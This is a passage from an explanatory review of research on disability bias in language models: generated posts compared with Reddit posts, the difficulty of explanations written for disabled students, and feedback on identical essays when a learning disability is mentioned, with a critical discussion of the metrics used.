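Comparing two sets of generated stories shows how a label changes them, but not which set is more realistic. Bombieri and colleagues used Reddit posts by disabled people as something closer to an outside standard. The posts came from a general forum on disability and from forums on blindness, autism, depression, deafness and cerebral palsy. A model first picked out posts in which writers discussed their own disability, and three people then checked the sample.

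A classifier for signs of depression showed an equally sharp contrast in tone between these posts and the models' cheerful ones. It detected these signs in about 47% of the real posts, but in 4% of Gemini's, one of Mixtral's posts and none of GPT-4o-mini's.

The depression forum can't have caused most of this gap. It supplied 204 of the 1,249 real posts (16%), and the models wrote as someone with depression in a similar share of theirs, one sixth. Even if the classifier marked every post from the depression forum, it must also have marked at least 36% of the posts from the other forums. An earlier version of the work, *Do LLMs Authentically Represent Affective Experiences of People with Disabilities* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2025), adds that the few generated posts with signs of depression all came from prompts about depression. Even for Gemini, therefore, only about 15 of the 60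 posts written as a person with depression showed signs of it.

The generated posts also differed from the real ones in their wording. "Share", "community", "journey", "grateful" and "inclusion" were typical of the generated posts, and "job", "pain", "school", "doctor" and "money" of the real ones. Real writers used "disabled" more often, while the models used "differently" more often. "Career" was less typical of the posts the models wrote as disabled people than of either real disabled people's posts or the posts the models wrote as "a person".

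The comparison still exaggerates the gap. People often turn to forums when something has gone wrong, whereas the prompts asked the models to introduce themselves, which invites cheerful writing. Anyone might use words such as "share", "community" and "excited" to greet a new group. The models' posts as "a person" were equally cheerful, which suggests that much of the cheerfulness is simply how these chatbots write. It does more damage to the portrayal of disabled people, however, because it hides obstacles such as broken lifts and refused job applications as well as bad moods.

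### Why removing negative words is not enough

A company that wants its chatbot to be kind about disability might train it to avoid negative words. The tone scores would improve, but the portrayal might not. Two invented sentences show the difficulty:

- "Sam is angry because the school lift is broken again."
- "Sam never complains about the lift, and his courage inspires us all."

A word-list program would probably rate the first as negative and the second as positive. Yet in the first, Sam is a boy with a reasonable complaint, and the reader learns what the school should fix. The second leaves out the words "angry" and "broken", and with them the cause of the problem. The lift is still broken, but the reader's attention is on Sam's character.

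The scoring method adds to the trouble. VADER, the word-list program that Bombieri and colleagues used, adds up the ratings of the words in a text, with some adjustments, and turns the total *x* into a score between −1 and +1:

$$S = \frac{x}{\sqrt{x^2 + 15}}$$

Bombieri and colleagues counted a post as positive if *S* was above 0.05, which happens when *x* exceeds about 0.2. Single words can score up to 4, so one mildly positive word is enough to make a post count as positive if its other words balance out. A post counted as positive can therefore contain many complaints. Some of the generated ones evidently did, since "frustration" and "overwhelming" were also typical of them.

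Bombieri and colleagues distinguish several problems with praise. Positive idealisation gives members of a group only flattering traits, so they are no longer portrayed as individuals. Toxic positivity uses optimism to deny or play down suffering, as in the sentence about Sam's courage. Overcompensation occurs when avoiding negative bias makes a model's praise unrealistically strong. Training against offensive text could plausibly cause all of these, but companies rarely publish the details of their filters, so outsiders can't easily trace a particular phrase to its cause.

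*Decoding Ableism in Large Language Models* analysed texts about people who differed in disability, gender and social class. It reported a marked improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, partly because GPT-4's texts were more positive. That was a real gain if the earlier texts were insulting. But once the insults are gone, a further rise in positivity may only mean more praise for disabled people doing ordinary things, such as getting out of bed, which would be a new fault.

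Aiming for the same share of negative posts as on Reddit would not help either. A story in which a blind boy cries because he is blind would get a similar score for negativity to one in which he cries because his teacher put the test on paper only, but the first repeats the stereotype of tragedy and the second describes a barrier that somebody could remove. An accurate portrayal depends on what causes the trouble, what else the person does that day and who gets to make decisions, which a count of sad words does not measure.

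### What reading and counting can each establish

A careful reader could have described the difference between the two blind boys after reading one story of each kind. Close reading can show that a fault exists, how it works and why a warm sentence may still demean someone. Readers can also find faults they weren't looking for, such as disability evasiveness, in which the other characters pretend not to see a disability. A program can search for "brave" or "needs help" but would struggle to search for this kind of pretence.

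Close reading can't show how common a fault is, or whether the disability label caused it. To find out, researchers need many stories, a comparison group and fixed scoring rules. Coffey and colleagues had many stories and a comparison group, and they found that five models erred in the same direction, which a reading of forty stories could not have shown. But the accuracy of an automated count depends on its categories. In an invented story, Ana's friends help her across a busy road, and she then helps them find the shop because she is the only one who remembers the way. A program that counts help given to disabled characters would record this as dependence, while most readers would see it as friendship.

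The methods work best in sequence. Researchers could read a few dozen stories to learn what goes wrong, define each problem, and have several people, some of them disabled, apply the definitions to a few hundred more. Once a model's scores agreed with theirs, it could score the remaining thousands. Researchers would also need to test how well the people agree with each other. The three people who checked the Reddit posts reached 0.875 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But they only had to decide whether a disabled person had written about themselves, and people judging whether a story is paternalistic would probably agree less.

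### Whether the stories change what pupils believe

Caitlin Baran, a Special Olympics athlete from Pennsylvania, fears that people who use AI may begin to treat people with intellectual disabilities as the AI does, and Special Olympics presents this as a reason for urgency. The fear is reasonable, but these studies don't show that it has come true, because none of them tested readers. Coffey and colleagues and Barron and colleagues examined stories, and Bombieri and colleagues examined posts.

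Indirect evidence makes it plausible that these stories affect how pupils see disability. Children often form misunderstandings about disability at a young age, according to *Elementary Students’ Conceptualizations of Disability in Written and Illustrated Forms* (2026), and such stereotypes can contribute to the exclusion of disabled classmates. *The Impact of Fiction on Perceptions of Disability* argues that books and films about people with developmental disabilities can widen adolescents' understanding of their lives. If so, poor fiction might narrow that understanding. But pupils also learn about disability from classmates, families and television, so a few stories about brave children in wheelchairs may have little further effect.

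An experiment could test whether chatbot stories affect how pupils treat disabled classmates. Researchers would randomly assign classes to read either unedited chatbot stories or versions corrected by a disabled writer, with the same plots and reading level. One story would have little effect, so the reading should last at least a term. For an 80% chance of detecting a small effect (0.2 standard deviations), each group would need about 390 pupils if their results were independent. Because classmates' results tend to be similar, the study would need more pupils. With classes of 25 and a correlation of 0.1 within each class, each group would need about 1,330 pupils, or 54 classes. A questionnaire alone would be a poor measure, since most pupils know which answers adults want to hear. It would be more revealing to record whom pupils choose as a partner for a science project and whether they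 let that partner handle the equipment.

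## Explanations made easier or harder for disabled students

When a student asks a chatbot to explain electric circuits, a stereotype may make that student's explanation too easy or too hard. Two audits have looked for this by telling models about a student's traits and measuring the difficulty of the explanations.

### Choosing an explanation and writing one

*LLMs are Biased Teachers* (Weissburg, Anand and colleagues, October 2024) reported tests of nine models in the role of teacher. Newer models have since replaced the three main ones, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. Each prompt described the student with one of 27 labels for disability, race, sex, religion, national origin or income. The disability labels included "physically disabled" and "neurodivergent", with "able-bodied" and "neurotypical" for comparison.

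In the first task, the model received ready-made explanations of a subject at three or five levels of difficulty, in random order, and chose one for the student. Most of the texts were news articles for people learning English. The easiest article on a meteor shower tells readers that it is beautiful and that people film it, while the hardest explains how particles break off a comet and enter the atmosphere. Other sets contained explanations based on WIRED magazine's videos, explanations written by GPT-4o, and competition maths problems with solutions. The mean choice value (MCV) is the average level that model *m* chooses for student *s*:

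$$\text{MCV}(m,s) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} m(C_t, s)$$

Here *T* is the set of subjects and *C*ₜ is the set of explanations available for subject *t*. A model that chooses levels 2, 3, 3 and 4 for a student has an MCV of 3.

In the second task, the model wrote its own explanations of 207 subjects. Three readability formulas then estimated the US school grade needed to read each one. If *G* is the average of the three estimates, the mean grade level (MGL) is

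$$\text{MGL}(m,s) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} G(m(t,s))$$

The instructions told the model to fit the explanation to the student "based on your estimation of their abilities", but gave only a label to describe the student. The model had to base its estimate on the label or ignore it. The test therefore shows how models estimate ability when asked to. A student who types "explain exchange rates" hasn't asked for an estimate, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary use.

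Grade level also doesn't measure some differences in content. GPT-4o explained exchange rates to a low-income student by describing two friends who trade apples and oranges, but assumed that a high-income student might know about international business. Even if both explanations had the same grade level, they would prepare students to discuss different things.

### A split result on disability

When GPT-4o chose news articles for students, it gave "physically disabled" and "neurodivergent" students harder ones, on average, than "able-bodied" and "neurotypical" students. Gemini and Llama also went against the stereotype when choosing articles. But when the three models wrote explanations, they wrote simpler ones for disabled students. Weissburg and colleagues consider both results harmful because students learn less well when material is too hard or too easy for them.

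Nobody has established why the two tasks gave opposite results. One guess is that the stereotype is easier to notice when a model chooses between levels. Picking the easiest text for a disabled student looks like prejudice, so safety training may push the model away from that choice, perhaps too far. When a model writes the text itself, it makes hundreds of small choices of words and examples, none of which looks like prejudice on its own.

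The choosing task may also be a poor measure of what a model assumes about ability. GPT-4o gave easier texts than expected to students labelled "expert" and "high-income". When the researchers asked why, it answered that advanced students are best suited to high-level explanations. "High-level" can mean either advanced or general, which may explain the easier texts. The writing task gave a more sensible order. GPT-4o's explanations were at about grade 7 for a child, 10 for a teenager, 13 for a college student, 17 for a graduate student and 20 for an expert.

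Still, the result for disability extended beyond news articles. GPT-4o also chose harder maths problems for disabled students, and it did so even when the prompt told the model that it was the student.

### What the bias scores leave out

To compare results across tasks, Weissburg and colleagues converted each MCV or MGL into a normalised score:

$$Z(m,s) = \frac{F(m,s) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

*F* is the MCV or MGL, while *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation across the labels in one category, such as disability. Two summary scores follow from it. Mean Absolute Bias (MAB) is the average size of the normalised scores, ignoring their signs. Maximum Difference Bias (MDB) is the highest normalised score minus the lowest:

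$$\text{MAB} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{s} |Z(m,s)| \qquad \text{MDB} = \max_s Z(m,s) - \min_s Z(m,s)$$

where *k* is the number of labels in the category. An invented example shows what happens to the size of a gap.

| Label | MCV, narrow spread | MCV, wide spread | Normalised score in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physically disabled | 3.2 | 4.55 | 1.34 |
| Neurodivergent | 3.1 | 3.55 | 0.45 |
| Neurotypical | 3.0 | 2.55 | −0.45 |
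| Able-bodied | 2.9 | 1.55 | −1.34 |

In the narrow case, the top and bottom groups differ by 0.3 of a level, which a student would hardly notice. In the wide case, they differ by three levels, roughly the difference between an explanation for a child and one for a university student. MAB is 0.89 and MDB is 2.68 in both cases, because dividing by *σ* removes the effect of the gap's size.

With four labels, MAB always lies between 0.71 and 1, and MDB between 2 and 2.83, unless all four scores are identical. Even a model with a trivial gap therefore scores well above zero. The highest possible MDB for a category with *k* labels is √(2*k*), so it rises with the number of labels. Disability was among the categories with the highest MDB, but this doesn't mean that disabled students faced the largest gaps.

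Weissburg and colleagues also tested for statistical significance and found that the differences between labels were very unlikely to be due to chance. But the news set contained 3,555 articles, enough to make even a tiny difference significant if it is consistent. The normalised scores reliably show the direction of a difference, but finding its size requires multiplying by *σ*, which the researchers give in an appendix. In the invented example, *σ* is 0.11 in the narrow case and 1.12 in the wide one, so the same MDB of 2.68 corresponds to differences of 0.3 and 3 levels.

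### Gaps measured in levels and grades

A later audit, *Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026), shows the size of the gap more clearly. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two open-weight models, Qwen 2.5-32B and GPT-OSS 20B, on similar tasks. Each prompt contained a whole profile, such as "Disabled Asian from Ivy League from Rural area Public school Male low-income", rather than a single label. Of the 100 Indian and 100 American profiles, about half in each set were labelled "disabled", with no disability specified, and the rest were labelled "able-bodied".

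When the models chose among five maths problems with solutions, disability made little difference. For GPT-4o, the gap between disabled and able-bodied students was never more than about 0.12 of a level. If GPT-4o's earlier preference for harder maths problems was of similar size, it hardly mattered in practice. However, the other traits in these profiles may have diluted the effect of disability. When GPT-4o-mini played the student, it chose an average level of 1.92 for disabled American students and 2.16 for able-bodied ones, a statistically significant gap but still only about a quarter of a level.

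The gaps were clearer when the models wrote explanations of problems from MATH-50, a set of competition maths problems, and JEEBench, which draws on the entrance exam for India's engineering colleges. The table gives the average grade level of the explanations for disabled students minus that for able-bodied students, calculated from each group's distance from the average. A negative number means disabled students got simpler text.

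| Model | American profiles, JEEBench | American profiles, MATH-50 | Indian profiles, JEEBench | Indian profiles, MATH-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.8 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| GPT-4o | −0.3 | −0.6 | almost none | −0.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.3 |

In Gupta and colleagues' audit, the pattern of simpler explanations for disabled students holds well for GPT-4o-mini and fairly well for GPT-4o, but not for the other two models. GPT-OSS wrote harder text for disabled students in both the Indian and American profiles. Qwen's direction changed with the country, though its gaps are small and some may be due to chance. Gupta and colleagues call simpler explanations one of the most consistent patterns in the audit, and mention GPT-OSS as an exception for Indian profiles. They link this exception to GPT-OSS's training in mathematical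 reasoning, which is possible, but the models differ in many other ways.

The audit also reports effect sizes as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{able-bodied}} - \bar{x}_{\text{disabled}}}{SD}$$

The largest effect of disability was *d* = 0.38, for GPT-4o-mini with American profiles on JEEBench, where the average grade level of the explanations was 11.33 for able-bodied students and 10.57 for disabled students. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen explanation for an able-bodied student would have a higher grade level than one for a disabled student about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. For the same model with Indian profiles on MATH-50, *d* was 0.18, which corresponds to about 55%.

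Gupta and colleagues conclude from these two figures that the bias is larger on JEEBench, but one figure is for American profiles and the other is for Indian ones. Among Indian profiles alone, *d* was still higher on JEEBench (0.25), but the gap in grade levels was smaller (0.50, compared with 0.62 on MATH-50). Explanations of the MATH-50 problems varied more in grade level, so a larger gap produced a smaller *d*. The gap in grade levels is the better measure of what a student would notice.

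The audit gives conflicting accounts of whether the model's role matters. According to its introduction, the effect of disability nearly doubles when the model plays the student rather than the teacher, but according to its appendix, the role has minimal impact. The results of the choosing task fit the appendix better. With American profiles, GPT-4o-mini's gap was about a quarter of a level in both roles, and GPT-OSS's was 0.26 levels as teacher and 0.05 as student.

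The disabled and able-bodied profiles also differed in other ways. With only about 50 of each, a few extra low-income profiles among the disabled students could create part of the gap. Gupta and colleagues checked this by varying one trait at a time and keeping the others neutral. Disabled students still tended to get simpler explanations, so an uneven mix of profiles is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

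### Disability combined with income, caste or race

The audit found a gap of 2.55 grade levels between the most privileged and the most marginalised profiles, but those profiles differ in income, college and other traits as well as disability. The largest gap for disability alone was 0.76 grade levels.

Much of such a gap could come from simple addition. For GPT-4o-mini with American profiles on JEEBench, the separate gaps were:

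| Comparison | Gap in grade levels |
|---|---|
| Able-bodied and disabled | 0.76 |
| High and low income | 0.61 |
| Ivy League and community college | 0.51 |
| Sum | 1.88 |

The grade levels vary more as Gupta and colleagues add traits to the profiles, with the variance rising from 3.77 to 5.31. They take this as evidence that a student with two disadvantages loses more than the sum of the separate losses. But the variance would also rise if each trait only added its own effect.

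A better test of whether disadvantages compound each other is whether disability lowers the grade level of explanations more for some groups than for others. India's official categories for college admission are Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes, Other Backward Classes and General, which covers everyone else. In GPT-4o-mini's explanations, disability lowered the grade level by 1.06 for students from Scheduled Tribes, 0.74 for General students, 0.68 for Other Backward Classes and 0.54 for Scheduled Castes. If the effects only added up, the four numbers would be about equal. The high figure for Scheduled Tribes supports the idea that disadvantages compound, but the low one for Scheduled Castes, who also face severe discrimination, goes against it. Only 20 of the profiles in the main Indian sample belonged to Scheduled Tribes, so some of the variation may be chance. Caste and race on their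 own had no significant effect in most conditions.

Disabled students received simpler explanations even when they attended the Indian Institutes of Technology, which are among India's most selective colleges. For profiles from these colleges, explanations averaged a grade level of 11.38 for students without a disability and 10.70 for students with one. All these students would have passed the same entrance exam, which is far better evidence of their ability in physics than whether they are disabled.

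Gupta and colleagues also print two of Qwen's explanations of the same circuit problem. A lamp and a capacitor share a 200-volt supply, the lamp takes 100 volts, and the student has to find the phase angle, or how far the current and the voltage are out of step. The explanation for an able-bodied, high-income man from a large city began with the calculation and scored 18.66. The one for a disabled, low-income man from a rural area included a promise of "simple language", defined the components first and scored 8.42. Both answers had a 512-token limit, which the second reached before getting to the phase angle.

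The two men differ in caste category, college and school board as well as disability, income and location, so comparing them can't show which trait caused the difference. The comparison does show a weakness in the measure, which doesn't assess whether the physics is right. The first explanation scored 18.66, which is supposed to mean text beyond university level, but both explanations wrongly subtract 100 from 200 to get 100 volts across the capacitor. The two voltages peak at different times, so the right figure is √(200² − 100²), or about 173 volts. The first explanation still reached the correct angle, 60 degrees, because the last step doesn't use the capacitor's voltage.

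### What readability formulas measure

Both audits average the same three formulas, which count the lengths of words and sentences:

$$\text{Flesch–Kincaid} = 0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

$$\text{Gunning Fog} = 0.4\left(\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 100\,\frac{\text{complex words}}{\text{words}}\right)$$

$$\text{Coleman–Liau} = 5.88\,\frac{\text{characters}}{\text{words}} - 29.6\,\frac{\text{sentences}}{\text{words}} - 15.8$$

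"Complex words" have three or more syllables. None of the formulas accounts for what the words mean. "Time runs slow near a black hole" scores below first grade on Flesch–Kincaid, while "Elephants are extraordinarily enormous animals" scores above grade 20. A six-year-old could understand the second sentence if someone read it aloud, but explaining why the first is true takes years of studying physics.

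Differences in sentence length alone can produce gaps as large as those in the audits. Suppose an explanation averages 20 words per sentence, with 1.5 syllables and 4.7 characters per word, and one word in ten is complex. The formulas give grade levels of 9.9, 12.0 and 10.4, an average of 10.8. If an editor splits every sentence in half without changing any words, the average falls to 7.6. This drop of about three grades is larger than the gap of 2.55 between the most and least privileged profiles, although the explanation keeps every fact and step. Shortening the sentences from 20 words to between 17 and 18 would match the largest gap for disability.

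Readability formulas work even less well on maths. Scores for individual explanations in Gupta and colleagues' audit ranged from grade 0.99 to grade 30.91, the upper end of which is beyond any school grade. The formulas may count a column of equations without full stops as one very long sentence and a list of short steps as many short ones, so some of the difference between two explanations' scores could come from their layout.

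The formulas are still useful for detecting changes in a model's style. Weissburg and colleagues' scores rose in the expected order from explanations for children to those for experts, so a lower score probably means that the model was writing for a less advanced reader. Explanations for teenagers and college students were about three grades apart. The largest gap for disability is about a quarter of that, which is noticeable on average but easy to miss in a single answer.

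Readability formulas can't detect whether an explanation has lost a step or an idea. A physics teacher could check by reading pairs of explanations, without knowing which student each was for, and listing the concepts, steps and errors in each. If both versions covered the same physics, the model would have changed only the wording, but if the disabled student's version left out the phase angle, for example, that student would have lost part of the lesson.

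### When a simpler text helps

Simpler wording can be a good accommodation. A student with dyslexia may read an explanation faster when the sentences are short, and still solve the same problem as everyone else. A student with an intellectual disability may need short sentences and also a smaller first step. A student's use of a wheelchair is not a reason to make either change. The label "disabled" covers all three students, so a model that simplifies its explanation whenever a prompt contains the word will help some students by accident and hold others back.

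Gupta and colleagues object to the model's reason for simplifying. They accept that simpler English might help Indian students who went to school in Hindi, but point out that the model infers weak English from the student's background alone. The same objection applies to disability, and it is strongest for Weissburg and colleagues' label "physically disabled", which gives no reason to expect difficulty with reading or physics. Gupta and colleagues make no claim about which level is best, and neither audit tested whether students learned more from one version than another.

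Students may find it harder to notice when an explanation is too easy than when it is too hard. They know when they can't follow a text and can ask for a simpler one, though some will blame themselves instead. They may not discover until the exam that a clear, friendly explanation left out the difficult part.

Telling a chatbot what a student can do may reduce the problem. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.2, as school counsellors. The models answered questions about 900 short case descriptions, in which the researchers changed only the student's race and gender, social class or immigrant background. On a four-point scale, the average bias was 0.19 when the description was vague and 0.07 when it gave concrete facts such as grades and attendance.

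Adamczyk and colleagues did not test disability or explanations, so applying their result here is an extrapolation. If it holds, both audits may overstate the gap for students whose earlier work is available to the chatbot, because the audits' prompts contained no evidence of ability except, at most, the name of a college. Gupta and colleagues expect the opposite, because real products use more personal details and each may add its own bias. Both could be right, since a postcode may lead the chatbot to make another assumption about a student, while a solved problem gives it some evidence of ability to use instead.

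Gupta and colleagues recommend that educational tools offer explanations at several levels and let students choose. With an ordinary chatbot, a student can do something similar by describing what they need instead of their diagnosis: "Use short sentences, but keep all the maths. I can do series circuits, but I get lost at phase angles."

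## Feedback on identical essays when a learning disability is mentioned

In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models comment on 600 essays and found that adding one sentence about a learning disability changed the wording of the feedback. A chatbot explaining a topic may know nothing about the student except a label, but these models also had the student's own work to go by. The label still affected the feedback, although evidence of ability seemed to displace assumptions in the counselling tests.

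### The essays and the added sentence

The three Stanford researchers took the essays from PERSUADE, a public collection of student writing. Eighth-graders, who are about 13 or 14, wrote all of them. Half were letters to a principal about whether the school should require community service. In the other half, students wrote as a NASA scientist and argued that the "Face on Mars" is a natural landform rather than something aliens built.

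The study tested two OpenAI models (GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5-turbo) and two Meta models (Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B). The basic prompt told the model to act as a middle-school English teacher and comment on particular excerpts in ways that would "best address the student's needs" and help with revision. The disability version added "The student has a learning disability designation." Running both prompts on 600 essays with four models produced 2,400 sets of feedback with the label and 2,400 without it. Other versions described the student's race, sex, achievement, motivation or status as an English language learner.

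As in Weissburg and colleagues' audit, the prompt asks the model to adapt its response to the student but describes the student only as having a learning disability. The test therefore shows how a model adapts when it has only that label. A teacher makes much the same request by pasting in an essay with a line from the student's IEP.

### Finding the words that go with the label

Tan and colleagues pooled the feedback of each kind and compared how often each word occurred. They used a log-odds ratio, which political scientists had developed to find the words that distinguish one party's speeches from another's. In its standard form, the score for a word *w* is

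$$\delta_w = \log\frac{y_w^{L}+\alpha_w}{n^{L}+\alpha_0-y_w^{L}-\alpha_w} - \log\frac{y_w^{B}+\alpha_w}{n^{B}+\alpha_0-y_w^{B}-\alpha_w}$$

In this formula, *y* is the number of times the word occurs and *n* is the total number of words, in either the labelled feedback (*L*) or the baseline feedback without a label (*B*). The term *α*<sub>w</sub> is an extra count based on how common the word is in all the feedback, and *α*₀ is the sum of these extra counts. They pull the scores of rare words towards zero, so that a word doesn't look important just because it happened to occur four times in one set and once in the other.

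Dividing the score by its standard error gives a z-score, which measures how clearly the difference stands out from chance:

$$z_w = \frac{\delta_w}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{y_w^{L}+\alpha_w}+\dfrac{1}{y_w^{B}+\alpha_w}}}$$

An invented example shows why the second step matters. Ignoring the extra counts, suppose "try" occurs 600 times in 50,000 words of labelled feedback and 300 times in 50,000 words of baseline feedback. Its log-odds ratio is 0.70 and its z-score is 9.9. A word that occurs six times in the labelled feedback and three times in the baseline feedback has almost the same log-odds ratio, but its z-score is only 0.98.

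Tan and colleagues kept words that occurred at least 30 times and had a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96. About 5% of words unaffected by the label would pass this z-score cut-off by chance, or about 50 in every 1,000. The researchers then removed topic words such as "alien", merged near-synonyms, concentrated on words that passed for more than one model, and kept the 20 with the highest z-scores, so few of those 20 are likely to be chance results.

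The z-scores are probably too high, because the formula treats every occurrence of a word as independent, while a model that writes "try" in one comment may well repeat it in the next. Comparing the two essay topics gives better evidence. For learning needs and motivation, 63% to 72% of the top words were the same for both topics.

### More "shorter", less "reasoning"

The table sorts the 20 words on each list loosely by what they do in a comment.

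| Kind of word | More common with the label | Less common with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Addressing the student | try, help, let's, you, we, remember, check, catch, careful | consider, seems, feel |
| Length, clarity and style | understand, easier, break down, reader, follow, clearer, shorter, long, simpler | rephrasing, revising, formal, specific, directly, abrupt, vague |
| Ideas and argument | none | argument, reasoning, analysis, support, statement, how, providing, benefit, address |
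| Praise | great, start | compelling |

All 600 students had to argue for a position, yet "argument", "reasoning" and "analysis" became less common when the prompt mentioned a learning disability. The comments focused more on sentence length and clarity. The models also used "consider" less, and "try", "remember" and "let's" more. "Consider" leaves the decision to the writer, whereas "try" and "remember" are gentle instructions and "let's" suggests that the student needs someone to work with. "Consider" was also at the top of the list of words that the models used less for low achievers, English language learners and unmotivated students.

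Tan and colleagues quote two comments that illustrate the contrast. For a student with a learning disability, GPT-4o began "Great start to your argument!" and suggested splitting a sentence into shorter ones to help readers who struggle with long sentences. When the student had no label, GPT-3.5-turbo called "item" a "vague word choice", suggested "policy" or "initiative", and asked the student to explain how community service makes a community feel safer. Splitting a sentence requires less of a student than finding a better word and extending the reasoning.

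However, these comments come from different models, so they are not a matched pair. The first is also an extreme case, since at least seven of its 34 words (21%) are on the list, about three times the average share in labelled feedback.

### How much the wording changes

To measure the overall change, Tan and colleagues calculated a concentration for each set of feedback *F*:

$$C(F) = 100 \times \frac{\text{words in } F \text{ that are on the list of 20}}{\text{all counted words in } F}$$

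The count excludes topic words and very common words such as "the". The average concentration was 3.26% without the label. The label roughly doubled it to about 6.6%, an increase of 3.33 percentage points after adjustment for the essay's score, the real student's characteristics, the topic and the model. The margin of error is about 0.2 points.

In feedback with 150 counted words, this means about ten marked words instead of five. A student would probably not notice this in one set of comments, and The Hechinger Report makes the same point about all the differences in the study. The effect would matter more for a student who receives such comments on every draft for a year.

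Tan and colleagues write that racial descriptions produced the largest proportional increases. This is true for students described as Black (180%) or Hispanic (118%) but not Asian (59%), since mentioning a learning disability produced an increase of 102%. They also report that the added descriptions often had about ten times as much effect as the real characteristics of the students or essays. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers chose the words based on how they varied with the descriptions, not with the quality of the writing.

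### How much of the rise comes from the design

The researchers compared "Black" with "White" and "unmotivated" with "motivated", but they compared "has a learning disability designation" with no description at all. As with the stories about people with intellectual disabilities, part of the difference in feedback may come from mentioning any trait, not a learning disability in particular.

The other comparisons show roughly how large the effect of describing a student at all could be. Calling a student White raised the share of words on the "Black" list by 0.35 points, about a fifth of the 1.87 points from calling the student Black. Calling a student motivated raised the share of "unmotivated" words by 0.96 points, also about a fifth of the increase from calling the student unmotivated. If the same proportion held for disability, about 0.7 of the 3.33 points would come from describing the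 student at all.

The true figure could be higher because of how the researchers built the lists. The "Black" list contains words that distinguish feedback for Black students from feedback for White students, so it omits words that both descriptions make more common. The disability list may well include such words. Researchers could estimate how many by adding a control sentence such as "The student takes the bus to school."

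Still, the models did respond to the student descriptions. Describing a student as high-achieving cut the share of feedback words on the "low achievement" list by 4.25 points. Seven of the 20 disability words ("try", "great", "let's", "you", "we", "remember" and "start") are also on the "unmotivated" list, and those words did distinguish feedback for unmotivated students from feedback for motivated ones. Much of the wording associated with a learning disability may therefore be a general style the models use for students who seem to need encouragement.

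A second problem is that Tan and colleagues seem to have chosen the 20 words from the same feedback in which they counted them. They chose words for being more common with the label, so some rise was certain even if the label had no effect.

The size of this effect depends on the amount of text. Suppose each set of feedback has 100 counted words, the researchers choose from 1,000 different words, and the label has no effect. The 20 words with the highest z-scores would still show a combined rise of about 0.6 points by chance. If this estimate and the one for adding any description are about right, some two of the 3.33 points remain. Both estimates are rough, but neither problem seems large enough to explain the whole result.

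Choosing the words from the Mars essays and counting them in the community service essays would remove the second problem. In a separate check, Tan and colleagues counted the words in new feedback, for which the prompt gave only a student's name. The share of disability words was slightly higher for names that were not typically White or male, though the results were noisy. So the list can pick up differences in new text, but this check didn't include the disability sentence.

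The models are also old. *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race* (Sparks, 2026) notes that school products such as MagicSchool commonly run on the models in the study, but that newer ones were already available when the study appeared. Tan and colleagues predict that larger or better-designed models alone will not solve the problem. They may be right, but their main results pool the four models, which means those results can't show whether the bias is shrinking. Repeating the test on current models would be easy, since the essays are public and the article prints the prompts.

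### Withheld criticism and excess praise

Tan and colleagues use two terms from research on how teachers respond to students from racial minorities. Positive feedback bias is the overuse of praise. Feedback withholding bias is a reluctance to give substantial criticism, which that research attributes to teachers' fear of appearing racist. Tan and colleagues conclude that students described as having a learning disability received more praise and less constructive criticism.

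The evidence for the second claim is better. "Vague" and "abrupt", which describe faults, became less common, as did most of the vocabulary for discussing an argument. But "shorter", "clearer" and "simpler" usually imply a fault too, so the criticism may have shifted from the ideas to the sentences without decreasing overall. The evidence on praise is mixed, because "great" became more common and "compelling" less common. A teacher can write "great start" on almost any essay, whereas "compelling" means that the argument worked. The praise seems to have become vaguer, but it did not clearly increase.

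The models also responded differently to a learning disability than to poor academic performance. When the prompt described a student as failing to meet academic standards, the models used words such as "error", "unclear" and "vague" more often than for high achievers, and their comments were often curt. They used softer language when the prompt mentioned a learning disability. The two comparisons use different reference groups, but they suggest that the models associate disability with a need for protection as well as with low ability.

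Word counts don't show how many criticisms a student received. "Great, but where is your evidence?" contains a word of praise and a serious objection. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026) uses a more suitable method, sorting each comment by its purpose, such as correcting a mistake, asking for elaboration or giving praise. In its data on teachers' feedback, praise made up 42% of the comments to high-performing students and 27% of those to low-performing ones, so heavy praise can be a response to good work. It is suspicious when the essays are identical and only the label differs. The study did not test disability labels, but applying its categories to Tan and colleagues' feedback would show whether the label reduced the number of comments on reasoning.

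No students read the feedback, either. The gentler comments might have made them more willing to revise, or they might have shortened a few sentences and left a weak argument as it was. To find out, researchers could have students write an essay, give half of them feedback generated with the label and half feedback generated without it, and ask teachers who don't know which kind each student received to mark the second drafts.

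### When gentler feedback is good teaching

A good teacher might make some of these changes too. Many learning disabilities affect reading or writing, and a student who gets lost in a 50-word sentence may need to split it before anyone can discuss the argument. A student whose essays have been heavily corrected for years may need encouragement to revise at all.

The feedback given without a label is also a poor standard for comparison, so feedback that differs from it isn't necessarily worse. More than 10% of the counted words in the unlabeled feedback were already on the "low achievement" list, and Tan described it to The Hechinger Report as rather discouraging and focused on corrections.

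"Learning disability", like "disabled", covers students with different needs, including some who have trouble only with arithmetic, so the essay is a better guide to feedback than the label. The model can recommend splitting a sentence that is too long, whoever wrote it, but the label alone is no reason to recommend shorter sentences.

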